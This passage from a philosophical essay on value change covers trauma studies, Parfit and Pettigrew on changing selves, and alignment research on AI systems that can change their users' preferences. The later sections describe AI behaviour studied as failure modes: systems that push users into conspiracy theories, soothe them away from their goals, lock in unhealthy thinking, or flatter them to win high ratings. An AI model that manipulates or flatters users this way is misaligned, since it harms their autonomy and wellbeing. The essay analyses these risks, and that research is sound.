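All four would give the same answer to a survey that asked where they would rather live. Games played for money have the same problem. A researcher might call people impatient for choosing a small sum tomorrow over a larger one in two weeks, but some of them may doubt that the researcher will come back, and others may be upset or may not have followed the question. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and ways of choosing. Trauma makes the two harder to separate because it can change both at once.

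### Recalled fear in Afghanistan

In *Violence and Risk Preference*, Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014) tried to separate the lasting effects of violence from those of being reminded of something frightening. They surveyed people in 12 Afghan provincial centres in December 2010 and based their main results on 816 respondents.

Each person made two series of hypothetical choices. In the first, they chose between 150 afghanis for certain, about a day's wages, and a gamble that paid 450 with probability q and otherwise nothing. In the second, an even chance of 450 or 150 replaced the certain 150. The interviewers raised q in steps from 10 to 100 percent to find where the person switched to the gamble. If 0 afghanis has a value of 0 and 450 has a value of 1, the switching points give two estimates of v, the value of 150:

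With a certain option: v = q

With two gambles: 0.5v + 0.5 = q, so v = (q − 0.5) / 0.5

Under standard decision theory, the two estimates should be equal, and both should be 1/3 for someone who cares only about the average payout. Among people who were not given a frightening reminder, they averaged 0.62 and 0.26. Callen and colleagues call the difference, about 0.37, a *certainty premium*, because people seemed to value the 150 more when it was certain.

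Just before these choices, the interviewers asked a random third of the participants to describe something that had frightened them in the past year. The others described a happy event or any event they liked. The researchers also used military records to find out which neighbourhoods had seen a successful attack within a kilometre between 2002 and early 2010. Their estimates imply these certainty premiums:

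| | No frightening memory | Frightening memory |
|---|---|---|
| No attack nearby | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Attack nearby | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The attacks and the memories each made little difference alone, but together they raised the premium by about 0.06. Recent attacks mattered more than older ones. Failed attacks, such as bombs that soldiers found and cleared, had no such effect. Callen and colleagues conclude that violence may have made people's behaviour easier to alter by reminding them of fear, rather than changing their underlying attitudes to risk. That would put these people in the second row of the first table.

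In *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion* (2016), the economist Ferdinand Vieider doubts that the premium reflects a preference, because some people may switch near the middle of any list, whatever they want. Someone who switches at 0.55 in both lists will seem to value the 150 at 0.55 when it is certain and at 0.10 when it is not. Vieider therefore added a third list, in which the safer option was an even chance of 150 or nothing. If people like certainty, they should seem to value the 150 less in this list than when it is certain, but if they switch near the middle, they should seem to value it more. Among 865 villagers in India who played for real money, the estimate was 0.71 in the new list and 0.53 when the 150 was certain, which is strong evidence for switching near the middle.

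Vieider did not test the effect of frightening memories, but the Afghan figures allow a similar explanation. Among people near attacks, the estimates were about 0.63 and 0.27 for those without a frightening memory, and about 0.59 and 0.16 for those with one. Both estimates were closer in the second group to the values that switching in the middle would produce. Fear may have made it harder to concentrate on the questions, which would be a change in the capacity to choose. Callen and colleagues found no increase in obvious errors, such as switching back and forth, but acknowledge that these errors may have been too rare for a good test.

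### Generosity, risk and patience in Burundi

A civil war that began in Burundi in 1993 killed more than 300,000 people. In 2009, several years after the fighting, Voors, Nillesen and colleagues had 300 heads of households in 35 rural communities play games for real money (*Violent conflict and behavior*, 2012). Armed groups had attacked 24 of the communities, and in the worst case had killed more than 15 percent of the inhabitants.

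In one game, people divided money between themselves and an anonymous neighbour. In another, they chose between a guaranteed sum and a 30 percent chance of a larger one. In the third, they decided how much interest they would want in return for waiting two weeks for a payment.

| | Scale | Average | Change for each 1 percent of inhabitants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity to a neighbour | 0 to 100 | 27 | +1.7 |
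| Willingness to gamble for gains | 0 to 3 | 1.9 | +0.06 |
| Interest needed to wait | 0 to 100 percent | 40 | +1.2 |

These estimates imply that a community that lost a tenth of its people would have a generosity score 17 points higher and a required interest rate 12 points higher. The results for patience were the least consistent, and violence had no clear effect on gambles over losses. Behaviour outside the games fitted the same pattern. People in harder-hit communities took part in more local organisations and grew more cash crops, which are riskier than food crops, but they invested less in their farms.

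Many people would call the greater generosity an improvement, but few would say the same of the impatience, which makes it harder for poor farmers to save. Taking more risks can be good or bad, depending on the risks.

Voors and colleagues discuss four possible explanations: the victims were different to begin with, or violence changed people's beliefs, their preferences, or how their communities worked. They found little sign that attackers had targeted particular kinds of people, and victims were no more pessimistic about their security than others. But nobody had played the games before the war, and the researchers did not ask participants how generous they expected their neighbours to be. Severe drought was also associated with a generosity score about 12 points higher, so the effect on generosity may not be specific to violence.

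Studies from other places have found conflicting effects on risk-taking. Violence after an election in Kenya interrupted a survey of more than five thousand young people, so researchers could compare those interviewed before and after it. *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* reports that the violence sharply increased aversion to risk, the opposite of the result in Burundi. Callen and colleagues cite one study in which evacuees from Hurricane Katrina took more risks, an effect that seemed to fade within a year, and another in which survivors of natural disasters took fewer risks for up to nine years. Dev's turn towards safety is therefore only one way people respond to such events.

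### War and cooperation

The finding about generosity has held up better. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies of people who had lived through wars. On average, exposure to violence raised an overall index of cooperation by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect was 0.18 in experimental games and close to zero for voting and self-reported trust in others. The overall effect was no smaller in studies done longer after a war, some more than ten years later, but this comparison is between studies of different wars and does not follow the same people over time.

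In one survey of more than 10,000 households in Sierra Leone, people whose households had directly suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings. More cooperative people might have been more likely to be targeted, so most of the studies adjust for wealth, status or location. Bauer and colleagues think these adjustments make a causal effect plausible but cannot prove it.

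The extra generosity went mainly to people's own group. In games with members of the same village, school class or team, the effect was about 0.25 standard deviations, but with outsiders it was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Among young street footballers in Sierra Leone, those who had seen more violence were more generous to their teammates but not to their opponents, and got more yellow and red cards. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had often fought neighbours, people exposed to the civil war trusted anonymous members of their own village less.

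These results partly fit Buchanan and Powell's theory that threats make morality more exclusive. On average, people did not treat outsiders worse, but the gap between how they treated insiders and outsiders grew. That is a small improvement if judged by generosity, but perhaps not if judged by impartiality. Bauer and colleagues warn that the same change could help a village rebuild and also deepen the divisions that lead to the next war.

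It is also unclear whether these people's fundamental preferences changed. A family that has lost its savings has good reason to stay on close terms with its neighbours, so its new interest in community meetings may be a derived preference. Bauer and colleagues describe another theory, that war makes people follow their group's norms more strictly. This would look like moral progress if the norm is to share food, but it would make people less tolerant if the norm is to condemn homosexuality.

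### Values before and after an attack

Surveys measure changes in values more directly than games do, provided that researchers happened to ask the questions before the event. *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident*, by Verkasalo and colleagues, compared matched samples totalling 419 Finnish adolescents surveyed before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those who answered the day after the attacks gave more importance to security than those who had answered before, but in the next two samples security fell back towards its earlier level. Stimulation, the value of an exciting and varied life, was lower after the attacks. The adolescents lived thousands of kilometres away and knew of the attacks mostly through the news, so the study shows how people respond to a threat rather than to a trauma of their own.

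In the United States, Peterson and Seligman analysed 4,817 people's answers to an online questionnaire about character. *Character strengths before and after September 11* (2003) reports that people who took it in the two months after the attacks scored higher on seven strengths, including gratitude, kindness, love and teamwork, than people who took it before. Ten months after the attacks, scores were still higher than before, but by somewhat less. However, the people who took it before and after the attacks were different people, and all of them had chosen to take it. The attacks might have attracted kinder people to a website about character, or made everyone more willing to describe themselves as kind.

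Panel surveys avoid this problem by following the same people. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) used an Australian panel that had begun before COVID-19. After the pandemic arrived, panel members gave more importance to values such as security and conformity, and less to openness to change. This was a real change within people, though most had experienced disruption and worry rather than trauma.

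When a shift fades within weeks, as the Finnish adolescents' did, mood and attention are the most likely explanation. The fading also fits Kiley and Vaisey's model of settled dispositions, in which outside influences wear off. But people also forget lessons, so they may have learned something even if the shift fades.

### Reported and measured growth

Some survivors of accidents, rape or serious illness say they came to value life more, feel closer to other people or see new possibilities. Psychologists call this *post-traumatic growth*. They usually measure it by asking people in a questionnaire how much they have changed because of the event. To answer accurately, a person has to remember what they used to be like, compare that with what they are like now, and work out how much of the difference the event caused.

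Frazier and colleagues tested such reports of growth in *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?* (2009). They asked students twice about their relationships, sense of meaning and similar matters, and 122 of the students had a traumatic experience in between. The growth these students reported was mostly unrelated to the change in their answers. Students who reported more growth tended to have become more distressed, while those whose answers had improved tended to have become less distressed. Saying that one has grown may therefore be partly a way of coping.

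The study followed students for only a couple of months, and deep changes may take years. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2019) reviewed longer studies and found gains in self-esteem, relationships and a sense of mastery after major events. But these gains followed happy events as well as terrible ones, and in most studies with a comparison group, people who had not experienced the event changed about as much. Some people surely grow after a trauma, but the evidence gives less support to the idea that suffering generally improves people. It is also a reason not to rely on survivors' own reports to judge whether they learned something.

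### Can a trauma teach?

The American philosopher Susan Brison was on a morning walk in the south of France in 1990 when a man attacked her from behind, raped her, strangled her and left her for dead in a ravine. In *Aftermath* (2002), she writes that she no longer felt she was the woman who had set out on the walk, and that she could not control her fear or her startled reactions. She argues that trauma cuts people off from their past and typically leaves them unable to imagine a future. This inability might also explain some of the impatience in Burundi. A person who cannot imagine next year has little reason to save for it, even if they would care about it as much as ever if they could imagine it.

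Brison also thought she had learned that the self depends on other people, who can destroy it and can help rebuild it by listening. She noticed, too, that many people looked for something she could have done to prevent the attack, because they wanted to keep believing that they were safe.

Her account supports the claim that a bad cause does not discredit an insight. A man who learns that he is allergic to nuts by nearly dying has still learned something true. An assault may likewise teach someone how bad an assault is, which crime figures do not convey. People who have never been attacked may also be poor judges of how much safety matters, if they stay calm only by not thinking about what could happen to them. In that case, the low weight they give to safety has a suspect cause too.

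The opposing argument is that the cause of a conviction matters when it would have produced the same conviction whether or not the conviction was right. If a blow to the head makes a woman believe that it is raining, she has not learned that it is raining, even if it is. Terror can make people cautious in both dangerous and safe places, so the fact that it made them cautious is no evidence that their caution is justified, though it may be. The conflicting results on risk strengthen this argument. If violence made people in Burundi more willing to take risks and people in Kenya less willing, they probably did not all learn the same truth about how much risk to accept, although the right amount could differ between the two countries.

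A survivor can reply that they have since thought it over and found good reasons for the new value. Such reflection can turn a change that began as an effect of fear into learning. But fear may also bias which reasons they find, by making them notice reports of crime and overlook evenings when nothing happens. It helps to check the reasons with people who have not been attacked, and with survivors who reached a different conclusion.

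It also helps to ask what the person claims to have learned, because one assault is good evidence of what assaults are like but very poor evidence of how common they are. Similarly, if the people in the war studies learned that others' suffering matters, it is hard to see why their generosity extended only to their own village. They may have learned something narrower, such as how much they owed to the neighbours who had helped them.

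### Two versions of Dev

Suppose first that the town scores 7 for safety and the city scores 5 because the town has fewer street assaults. Dev used to think of an assault as a few bruises and a lost phone, but now he knows it can mean a year of broken sleep. He avoids the underpass where a gang has attacked several people, but he is relaxed in busy streets. He would use the underpass again if the police caught the gang.

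In the second version, the town scores higher only because its roads are safer. Assaults are equally rare in both places. Dev is frightened everywhere, the wall does not calm him, and he would be just as frightened if nobody ever attacked anyone again. His weights are still 0.3 and 0.7, and he still picks the town.

The first Dev meets several of the conditions that would make Ana's change learning. He had overlooked something important, he gives safety more weight because of it, and his caution rises and falls with the danger. It does not count against him that the cause was violent. But his careful precautions do not show that safety deserves a weight of 0.7. Knowing how bad an assault is might justify 0.4 or 0.5, and his months indoors may have made him forget what he liked about going out.

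The second Dev has not learned that safety matters more, even if 0.7 is the right weight. He could still find a good reason for it, for example by learning how many people die on the city's roads and realising he had never taken those deaths seriously. Until then, treatment for his fear would probably help him more than an argument about his values. If his old weights returned as the fear went away, the assault had probably affected his mood or capacity to choose rather than his values. If he became calm and still gave safety 0.7, his values would have changed, but he would still need a reason to think they had changed for the better.

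## Whether the earlier or the later self should judge

If Dev becomes calm and still gives safety a weight of 0.7, we could ask him whether he is glad his values changed. An *endorsement test* accepts a value shift if the person approves of it, before or after it happens. Such tests are attractive because they leave the verdict to that person, so no outsider has to decide how much safety matters. But a change Dev now welcomes might have appalled him a year ago. Strohmaier and Messerli raise the same difficulty when they ask how a student should choose a course of study that may change which career the student wants.

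### A promise to a younger man

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist. Years later, he has lost them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

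Normally a person who has received a promise can release whoever made it, unless something clouds the recipient's judgment. If a smoker makes a friend promise to withhold cigarettes, the friend can ignore the smoker's later begging. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit concludes that if the wife still feels bound, she must believe that she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married, and that her husband is at most his "later self".

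Parfit defends this way of talking by comparing people with nations. Medieval England gradually became modern England, and historians can disagree about when one ended even if they know all the facts. He thinks that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can likewise be stronger or weaker. Losing enough of them is in some ways like dying. He says this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible, but he doesn't claim that it proves her right.

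If she is right, an earlier self can have a claim that the later self cannot cancel. But the same reasoning also counts against the young man. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves by a promise. And if the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man has given away an estate that somebody else was going to inherit. Dividing a life into selves therefore doesn't give either self the authority to decide, though both have a stake in the decision.

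Our sympathy for the young man may also come from his ideals. Suppose a young landowner who despised the peasants had made his wife promise to stop him if he ever turned socialist. Few people would want her to keep that promise, even though he bound himself in the same way.

### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes what a person values. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of someone who prefers a life without children but who, if they adopted a child, would bond with the child so strongly that they would come to prefer being a parent. If they do not adopt, they will keep their present preference. They will be glad of their choice either way, so their later approval cannot help them decide. Paul also argues that people cannot imagine their later self's point of view well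 enough to compare the two lives from the inside.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this argument to a test for *nudges* that Sunstein had earlier proposed with the economist Richard Thaler. Nudges change how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first. Under the test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would afterwards judge themselves better off. Suppose a government nudges the child-free person into adopting, and the new parent is delighted. The nudge passes, even though the government steered them towards something they did not want and they approve only because the nudge changed their values.

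A serious objection to Paul is that people know more about their later selves than she claims. The person in Pettigrew's example has talked to enough parents to predict the change. If nearly everyone like them comes to love being a parent, that is evidence about their own future values, even if they cannot yet feel the attraction. This is a good reply to the claim about imagination, but even a perfect forecast would only confirm that each possible self will prefer its own life. The person would still have to decide which self to listen to.

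Sometimes a person's later self will disapprove of whichever option she chooses. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Cheragh, who has been planning a great novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them, and she will wish she had not written it. If she does not write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

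Pettigrew gives a counterexample to the obvious repair, which is to require approval both before and after the nudge. A second would-be parent now values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If she adopts, she will value everything less, with parenthood at 12 and a child-free life at 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it would pass the test. But she would have given up a child-free life, which she would have continued to value at 120, for life as a parent, which she values at 12.

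### Combining the selves

Pettigrew suggests that someone facing such a choice should think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves, on whose behalf the present self decides. The score for a possible life x is a weighted average:

G(x) = α₁U₁(x) + α₂U₂(x) + … + αₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is how much the self at time i in that life values the life as a whole, and the weights α add up to 1. When a choice has uncertain results, the person also multiplies each score by its probability. The probabilities come from present beliefs alone, because all the selves want their beliefs to be true and the present self can use all the evidence so far. But a self whose utilities were left out would have grounds to complain.

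In both of Pettigrew's examples, the present self has three times the weight of the later one:

| | Present self (¾) | Later self (¼) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, adopts | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| First person, stays child-free | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second person, adopts | 128 | 12 | 99 |
| Second person, stays child-free | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Under this method, the first person should adopt and the second should not. Pettigrew would allow a nudge if the combined scores favour it both before and after the choice, since people may weight their selves differently at different times. He accepts that this could allow a government to nudge the first person to adopt.

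It is hard to decide how much weight each self should get. Pettigrew thinks that people owe at least some weight to every self, except one whose values they find morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices they now benefit from, or to a future self whom the decision will affect most. Beyond that, they are free to favour the selves they identify with. Many people have never thought about how to weigh their selves. Pettigrew would nudge them only if there were strong evidence that they would choose weights that supported the nudge, because otherwise governments could decide what their citizens want.

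In the first example, though, the exact weight hardly matters. Adoption wins as long as the later self gets more than a thirtieth of the total weight, because 128 is so much larger than the other numbers. Whether 128 is the right number matters far more. Utilities, like temperatures, have no natural unit. Dividing both of the new parent's scores by ten would describe the same preferences equally well, but adoption would then score 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12.8 = 9.2, and the advice would be to stay child-free.

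So the selves need a common scale. One proposal is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. But if a man then imagined a nightmare worse than any before, it would become his new 0, and the value of his lemon ice cream would rise. Pettigrew prefers to set the scale by having people compare differences in value. For example, a new police officer who has come to value conformity might judge that the value of her life has risen by as much as getting chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla used to raise it. Two such comparisons fix the scale. But she has to remember accurately how much she used to care, and the students who reported growth after a trauma were poor judges of how far they had changed.

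The advice can also depend on how much detail people use to describe their options. Pettigrew imagines considering whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the options are simply adopting or not adopting, adoption wins by 2 to 1. If they also specify whether Sophie turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, adoption loses by 0 to 1, because the parent's values will change as they learn which she is. Pettigrew proposes describing the options in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves, past, present or possible, would care about.

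A more basic problem is that the method counts the later self's approval even when manipulation produced it. Suppose the woman who joined the sect had faced the same scores as the first would-be parent, so that she would come to value life in the sect at 128. The method would have advised her to join unless she gave her later self almost no weight. Pettigrew allows her to give little weight to a self whose values seem alien to her, but the happy parent's values also seem alien beforehand. If the convert's values deserve less weight than the parent's, the reason must be something other than their scores.

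### Eight rules for an influential system

Carroll and colleagues faced the same choice between selves when they asked what an AI system should aim for if its actions can change the person it serves. They used their dynamic-reward model to define eight possible objectives. Here R(θ, t) is the score the person gives step t when in cognitive state θ. The person starts in state θ₀ and ends in θₙ.

They compared the objectives on several examples, including Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Another example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state, and any system that can plan ahead plans at least three steps.

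| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t): each step as scored by the self of that moment | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Σ R(θₙ, t): every step as scored by the last self | Shows him conspiracy theories | Encourages him until the last step, then stops |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t): every step as scored by the first self | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
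| Natural shifts reward | Each step as scored by the selves the person would probably have had if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but the system may not alter how the person's cognitive state develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The present self's score for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
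| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t): every step as scored by one self chosen as correct | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every possible self rates at least as high as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

People often understand their lives better in retrospect, which is a reason to let the final self judge. But this rule favors any influence that makes the person approve of it strongly enough. A system that showed Bob conspiracy theories just once would get a score of 100 from the Bob it had created, while one that did nothing would get 10 from natural Bob. The −100 that natural Bob would have given does not count. For Derek, the best plan under this rule is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop, presumably because his old ambition then returns and he admires the years he hated at the time. Carroll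 and colleagues think the rule resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can also score well by flattering them or hiding information.

Judging by the initial self seems to remove the incentive to change anyone, since the standard never moves. This protects natural Bob, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts work, the system will keep him one and draw him back in if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences at the outset and keeps encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user would later have questioned. Asking the user again from time to time may not help, because someone the system has kept in one state may sincerely ask to stay there.

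The same rule can also push people away from their initial values, as it does with Derek. His first self wants him to be a poet, so the system makes him one, and he comes to dislike poetry. The system then keeps satisfying an ambition he no longer has. Parfit's young Russian similarly asked his wife to hold him to his earlier wishes, but her refusal to release him would also benefit the peasants.

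Real-time reward scores each moment by the values the person holds at that moment. It would spare Derek, but it also rewards a system for making people easier to please. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than reminding her of her goal, so it soothes her, and she ends up happily eating fast food.

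Carroll and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Suppose a person has two possible states, and an influence can move them irreversibly from the first to the second. If the second state allows a higher average score per step, then the best way to maximize real-time reward over a long enough period is to make the change, however much the first self would object. For example, suppose a man's demanding tastes limit him to 5 points a day, but simpler tastes would give him 6. Even if changing his tastes caused a one-off loss of 1,000 points, his total score would be higher after 1,000 days than if the system had left him alone.

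A system that looks only one step ahead cannot plan such a campaign, but it can still do harm. For example, it will serve clickbait that pleases readers now and disillusions them later, which a system that looks further ahead might not do. Under the natural shifts rule, the judges are instead the selves the person would have become without the system. This allows people to develop, but it does not let the system help them become wiser than they would have been anyway, and the system still pushes Derek into poetry. The constrained rule stops the system from changing the course of people's values at all, so it prohibits manipulation but also any teaching that would change what they value. The privileged rule works well if somebody picks the right self, which is the original problem.

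### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues designed the eighth objective to allow influence when it is clearly welcome. It first requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*. For every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

expected Σ R(θ, t) under the policy ≥ expected Σ R(θ, t) under doing nothing

The system picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. By this standard, no self would have preferred the system to do nothing.

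In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes. Natural Bob loses 110 points every time he sees the content, so he vetoes it. Diana's scores match Bob's, so her tired self vetoes every nudge to exercise from her AI trainer. The trainer could play music that both of her selves enjoyed, but it could not do its main job. Carroll and colleagues consider this caution the rule's main weakness, but add that if no action passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

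The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist, because it covers every state that some policy could produce, including policies that nobody would choose. If a system could turn Ana into a fanatic who hated all discussion, the fanatic would have a veto over her conversations with her neighbours. Doing nothing is also not always a neutral choice. A news feed has to show its readers something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing serious news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

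### Approval before, after or both

The cases support a general argument against using approval as the standard:

1. A test that requires approval beforehand blocks learning that the earlier self could not yet appreciate. A bigot may be horrified at the prospect of losing his prejudice.
2. A test that requires approval only afterwards accepts any influence that produces the approval along with the change.
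3. A test that requires both still blocks the bigot's improvement, along with many other good changes. It also lets through some bad ones, as the second would-be parent shows.
4. A test that averages the selves, or picks one of them, needs a reason to trust some selves more than others, and their approval does not supply it.
5. So approval alone, whenever people give it, cannot separate learning from manipulation.

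A defender might reject the fourth step by appealing to people's meta-preferences. Pettigrew's Giang, for example, values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail will change him this way. His earlier self's approval seems a very good reason to let the change happen. But meta-preferences change too. A sect can teach a member to want never to doubt again, and we would then have to decide whether her new meta-preferences or her earlier ones have authority. The argument still allows approval to count as some evidence, particularly when it doesn't come from the influence being approved, as in Giang's case.

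Another reply is that the tests should require the approval of someone who is well informed and thinking clearly. Thaler and Sunstein's test already depends on what people would say if they had unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought. Pettigrew adds that we should ask whether they are glad that someone nudged them, because a person who wants to make their own mistakes may be glad of the result and still resent the nudge. Requiring informed approval does improve the tests, since Ben might stop approving of his new values once he knew how someone had selected his stories.

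But idealised approval brings back questions that the test was supposed to avoid. Suppose a government wants to nudge a worker into paying £200 a month into a pension instead of £140. Whether the idealised worker would approve depends partly on whether it is irrational to care much less about one's distant future, and experts disagree about that. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational. That respects the worker but gives strange results for the sect member, who believes doubt is an illness and would want the idealisation to cure it. Carroll and colleagues also point out that nobody can reach the ideal states philosophers describe, some of which require knowing everything, so someone has to guess what the ideal person would say.

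Giving someone more information also cannot undo a change in what they fundamentally want. The delighted new parent, like Beth after her brainwashing, can learn every detail of the scheme and still be glad about the result.

Asking people again months later, once the influence has stopped, whether they approve of how their values changed can expose approval that came from a passing mood. It is least informative about lasting changes, since a person permanently changed by an influence may give the same answer every year.

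### Four people and their former selves

Ana, Ben and Dev all valued the city at 6.4 and the town at 5.6, and now value them the other way round. Suppose we count only where each ends up living, and assume that the old and new selves use the same scale. If they had not changed, they would have stayed in the city and scored it at 6.4. After the change they live in the town, which the new self scores at 6.4 and the old self at 5.6. With equal weights, Pettigrew's formula gives 6.0 for changing and moving, which is lower than the 6.4 for staying as they were. The change also fails the eighth objective, because the old self would veto it. Both standards therefore count against Ana's conversations as much as against Ben's crime stories.

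Carla's result is different because the law would have kept her in the town whether or not she changed. If her values had stayed the same, she would have scored it at 5.6, so Pettigrew's formula favours the change by 6.0 to 5.6. The eighth objective permits it too, since each of her selves gives the town the same score either way. This is worrying because, if we take the law as given, a government could satisfy both standards by teaching her to like her confinement. Carla might have hated the idea of becoming content there, but the dynamic-reward model cannot directly score a change from one set of values to another, a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

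We would learn more by asking the four people for their views than we do from these scores. A year ago, Ana might have rejected her present weights but welcomed the conversations that led to them, which would mean she approved of how she changed but not of the result. Ben's approval should count for more if he still approves after seeing a fair sample of local news, and Carla's should count for more if she still approves once she can leave.

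Both versions of Dev may say they are glad to have become more careful. The frightened Dev's approval should count for more if he still gives it after treatment.

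## Judging a change by how it came about

If we trust the frightened Dev's approval more after treatment, we are already judging it by where it came from. A *process test* likewise accepts or rejects the value shift itself because of how it came about. Mele and Christman set conditions of this kind for responsibility and autonomy, but a general standard would also have to cover schools, websites and churches.

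### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *1. Premise one* (2023), Nora Ammann began a series of essays arguing that people's values really change, and that only some of these changes are legitimate. Legitimacy here depends on how a change happens, much as an election's fairness depends on how it is run rather than who wins.

Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he hears what his friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting and is obsessed a few weeks later. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between. What they value can't explain the difference, since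 all three end up loving jazz.

Ammann's criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then exploited her psychology. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the company's need for income influenced what the system suggested. She offers the criterion as a starting point that needs further testing.

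Some of Ammann's readers doubted this. One pointed out that people take on the values of almost every group they join. They pretend to hold the new values at first, but because others can spot pretence, they soon come to hold them for real. The reader thought this was usually fine, although nobody plans it. The same reader brought up a pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it one percent more like a mass murderer, and so more willing to take the next one. Someone could choose every pill freely and still end up a murderer. Ammann can consistently answer that a legitimate change may be a bad one, but then legitimacy alone can't show that anyone's values improved.

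Another reader held that people's deepest values should never change, and that what Ammann calls value change is only a change in the means to them. This turns Stigler and Becker's assumption that tastes are fixed into an ideal, though the reader accepted that real people are too inconsistent to live up to it. The ideal is unattractive for anyone who started out with bad values, since a man brought up to despise his neighbours as an end in itself would have to try to keep despising them.

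*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a workshop paper by Ammann, describes two risks, that AI systems might cause illegitimate changes in people's values and that they might prevent legitimate ones. A recommender system could cause illegitimate changes because making people more predictable improves its predictions.

Ammann explains the second risk with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value collapse*. People notice what they care about, so when they focus on a measure such as school grades, they pay less attention to things it leaves out, such as curiosity, and have fewer chances to discover that these matter to them. Suppose a company uses software to screen job applicants by the company's existing criteria. A human reader might come across an unusual applicant and realise that the company should want something else, but the software would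 reject the applicant before anyone had that thought. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they need room to change their minds. A test for manipulation alone would miss this harm, because the values of the people affected stay the same.

### Five conditions

Self-determination combines several conditions that a change can meet or fail separately.

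The first is openness about the influence. People who know that someone is trying to change them can take precautions, but these may not work. A casino could put up a notice explaining how its machines keep people playing, and some visitors would still come to care more about gambling than about their families. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) likewise holds that people can be manipulated even if they know how the manipulation works. Hidden influence can also do good. A woman might invite her prejudiced uncle to dinner with friends from the group he despises, without telling him why. If he comes to like them because they are kind and funny, her secrecy does not make his reason a bad one.

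Accurate information is not enough either. Ben's crime stories may all have been true. A newspaper that reported every burglary by an immigrant and no other burglaries could make its readers hate immigrants without printing anything false. The condition could also require a fair selection, but then someone has to decide what is fair. False information also sometimes leads people to a sound conclusion. A student might start to care about prisoners after reading a memoir with several invented scenes. If prisons really are as cruel as the memoir suggests, the student still has a good reason to care after learning that those scenes were made up.

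A third condition is that the person is able to think critically. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), by Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, cites Cass Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. But a clever, well-rested law student could study the arguments for serfdom, answer every objection he can think of and become a convinced defender of it. And a severely depressed father may be unable to think clearly about whether his children matter to him. If an antidepressant restores his concern for them, few people would object, even though the drug gives him no reasons for it.

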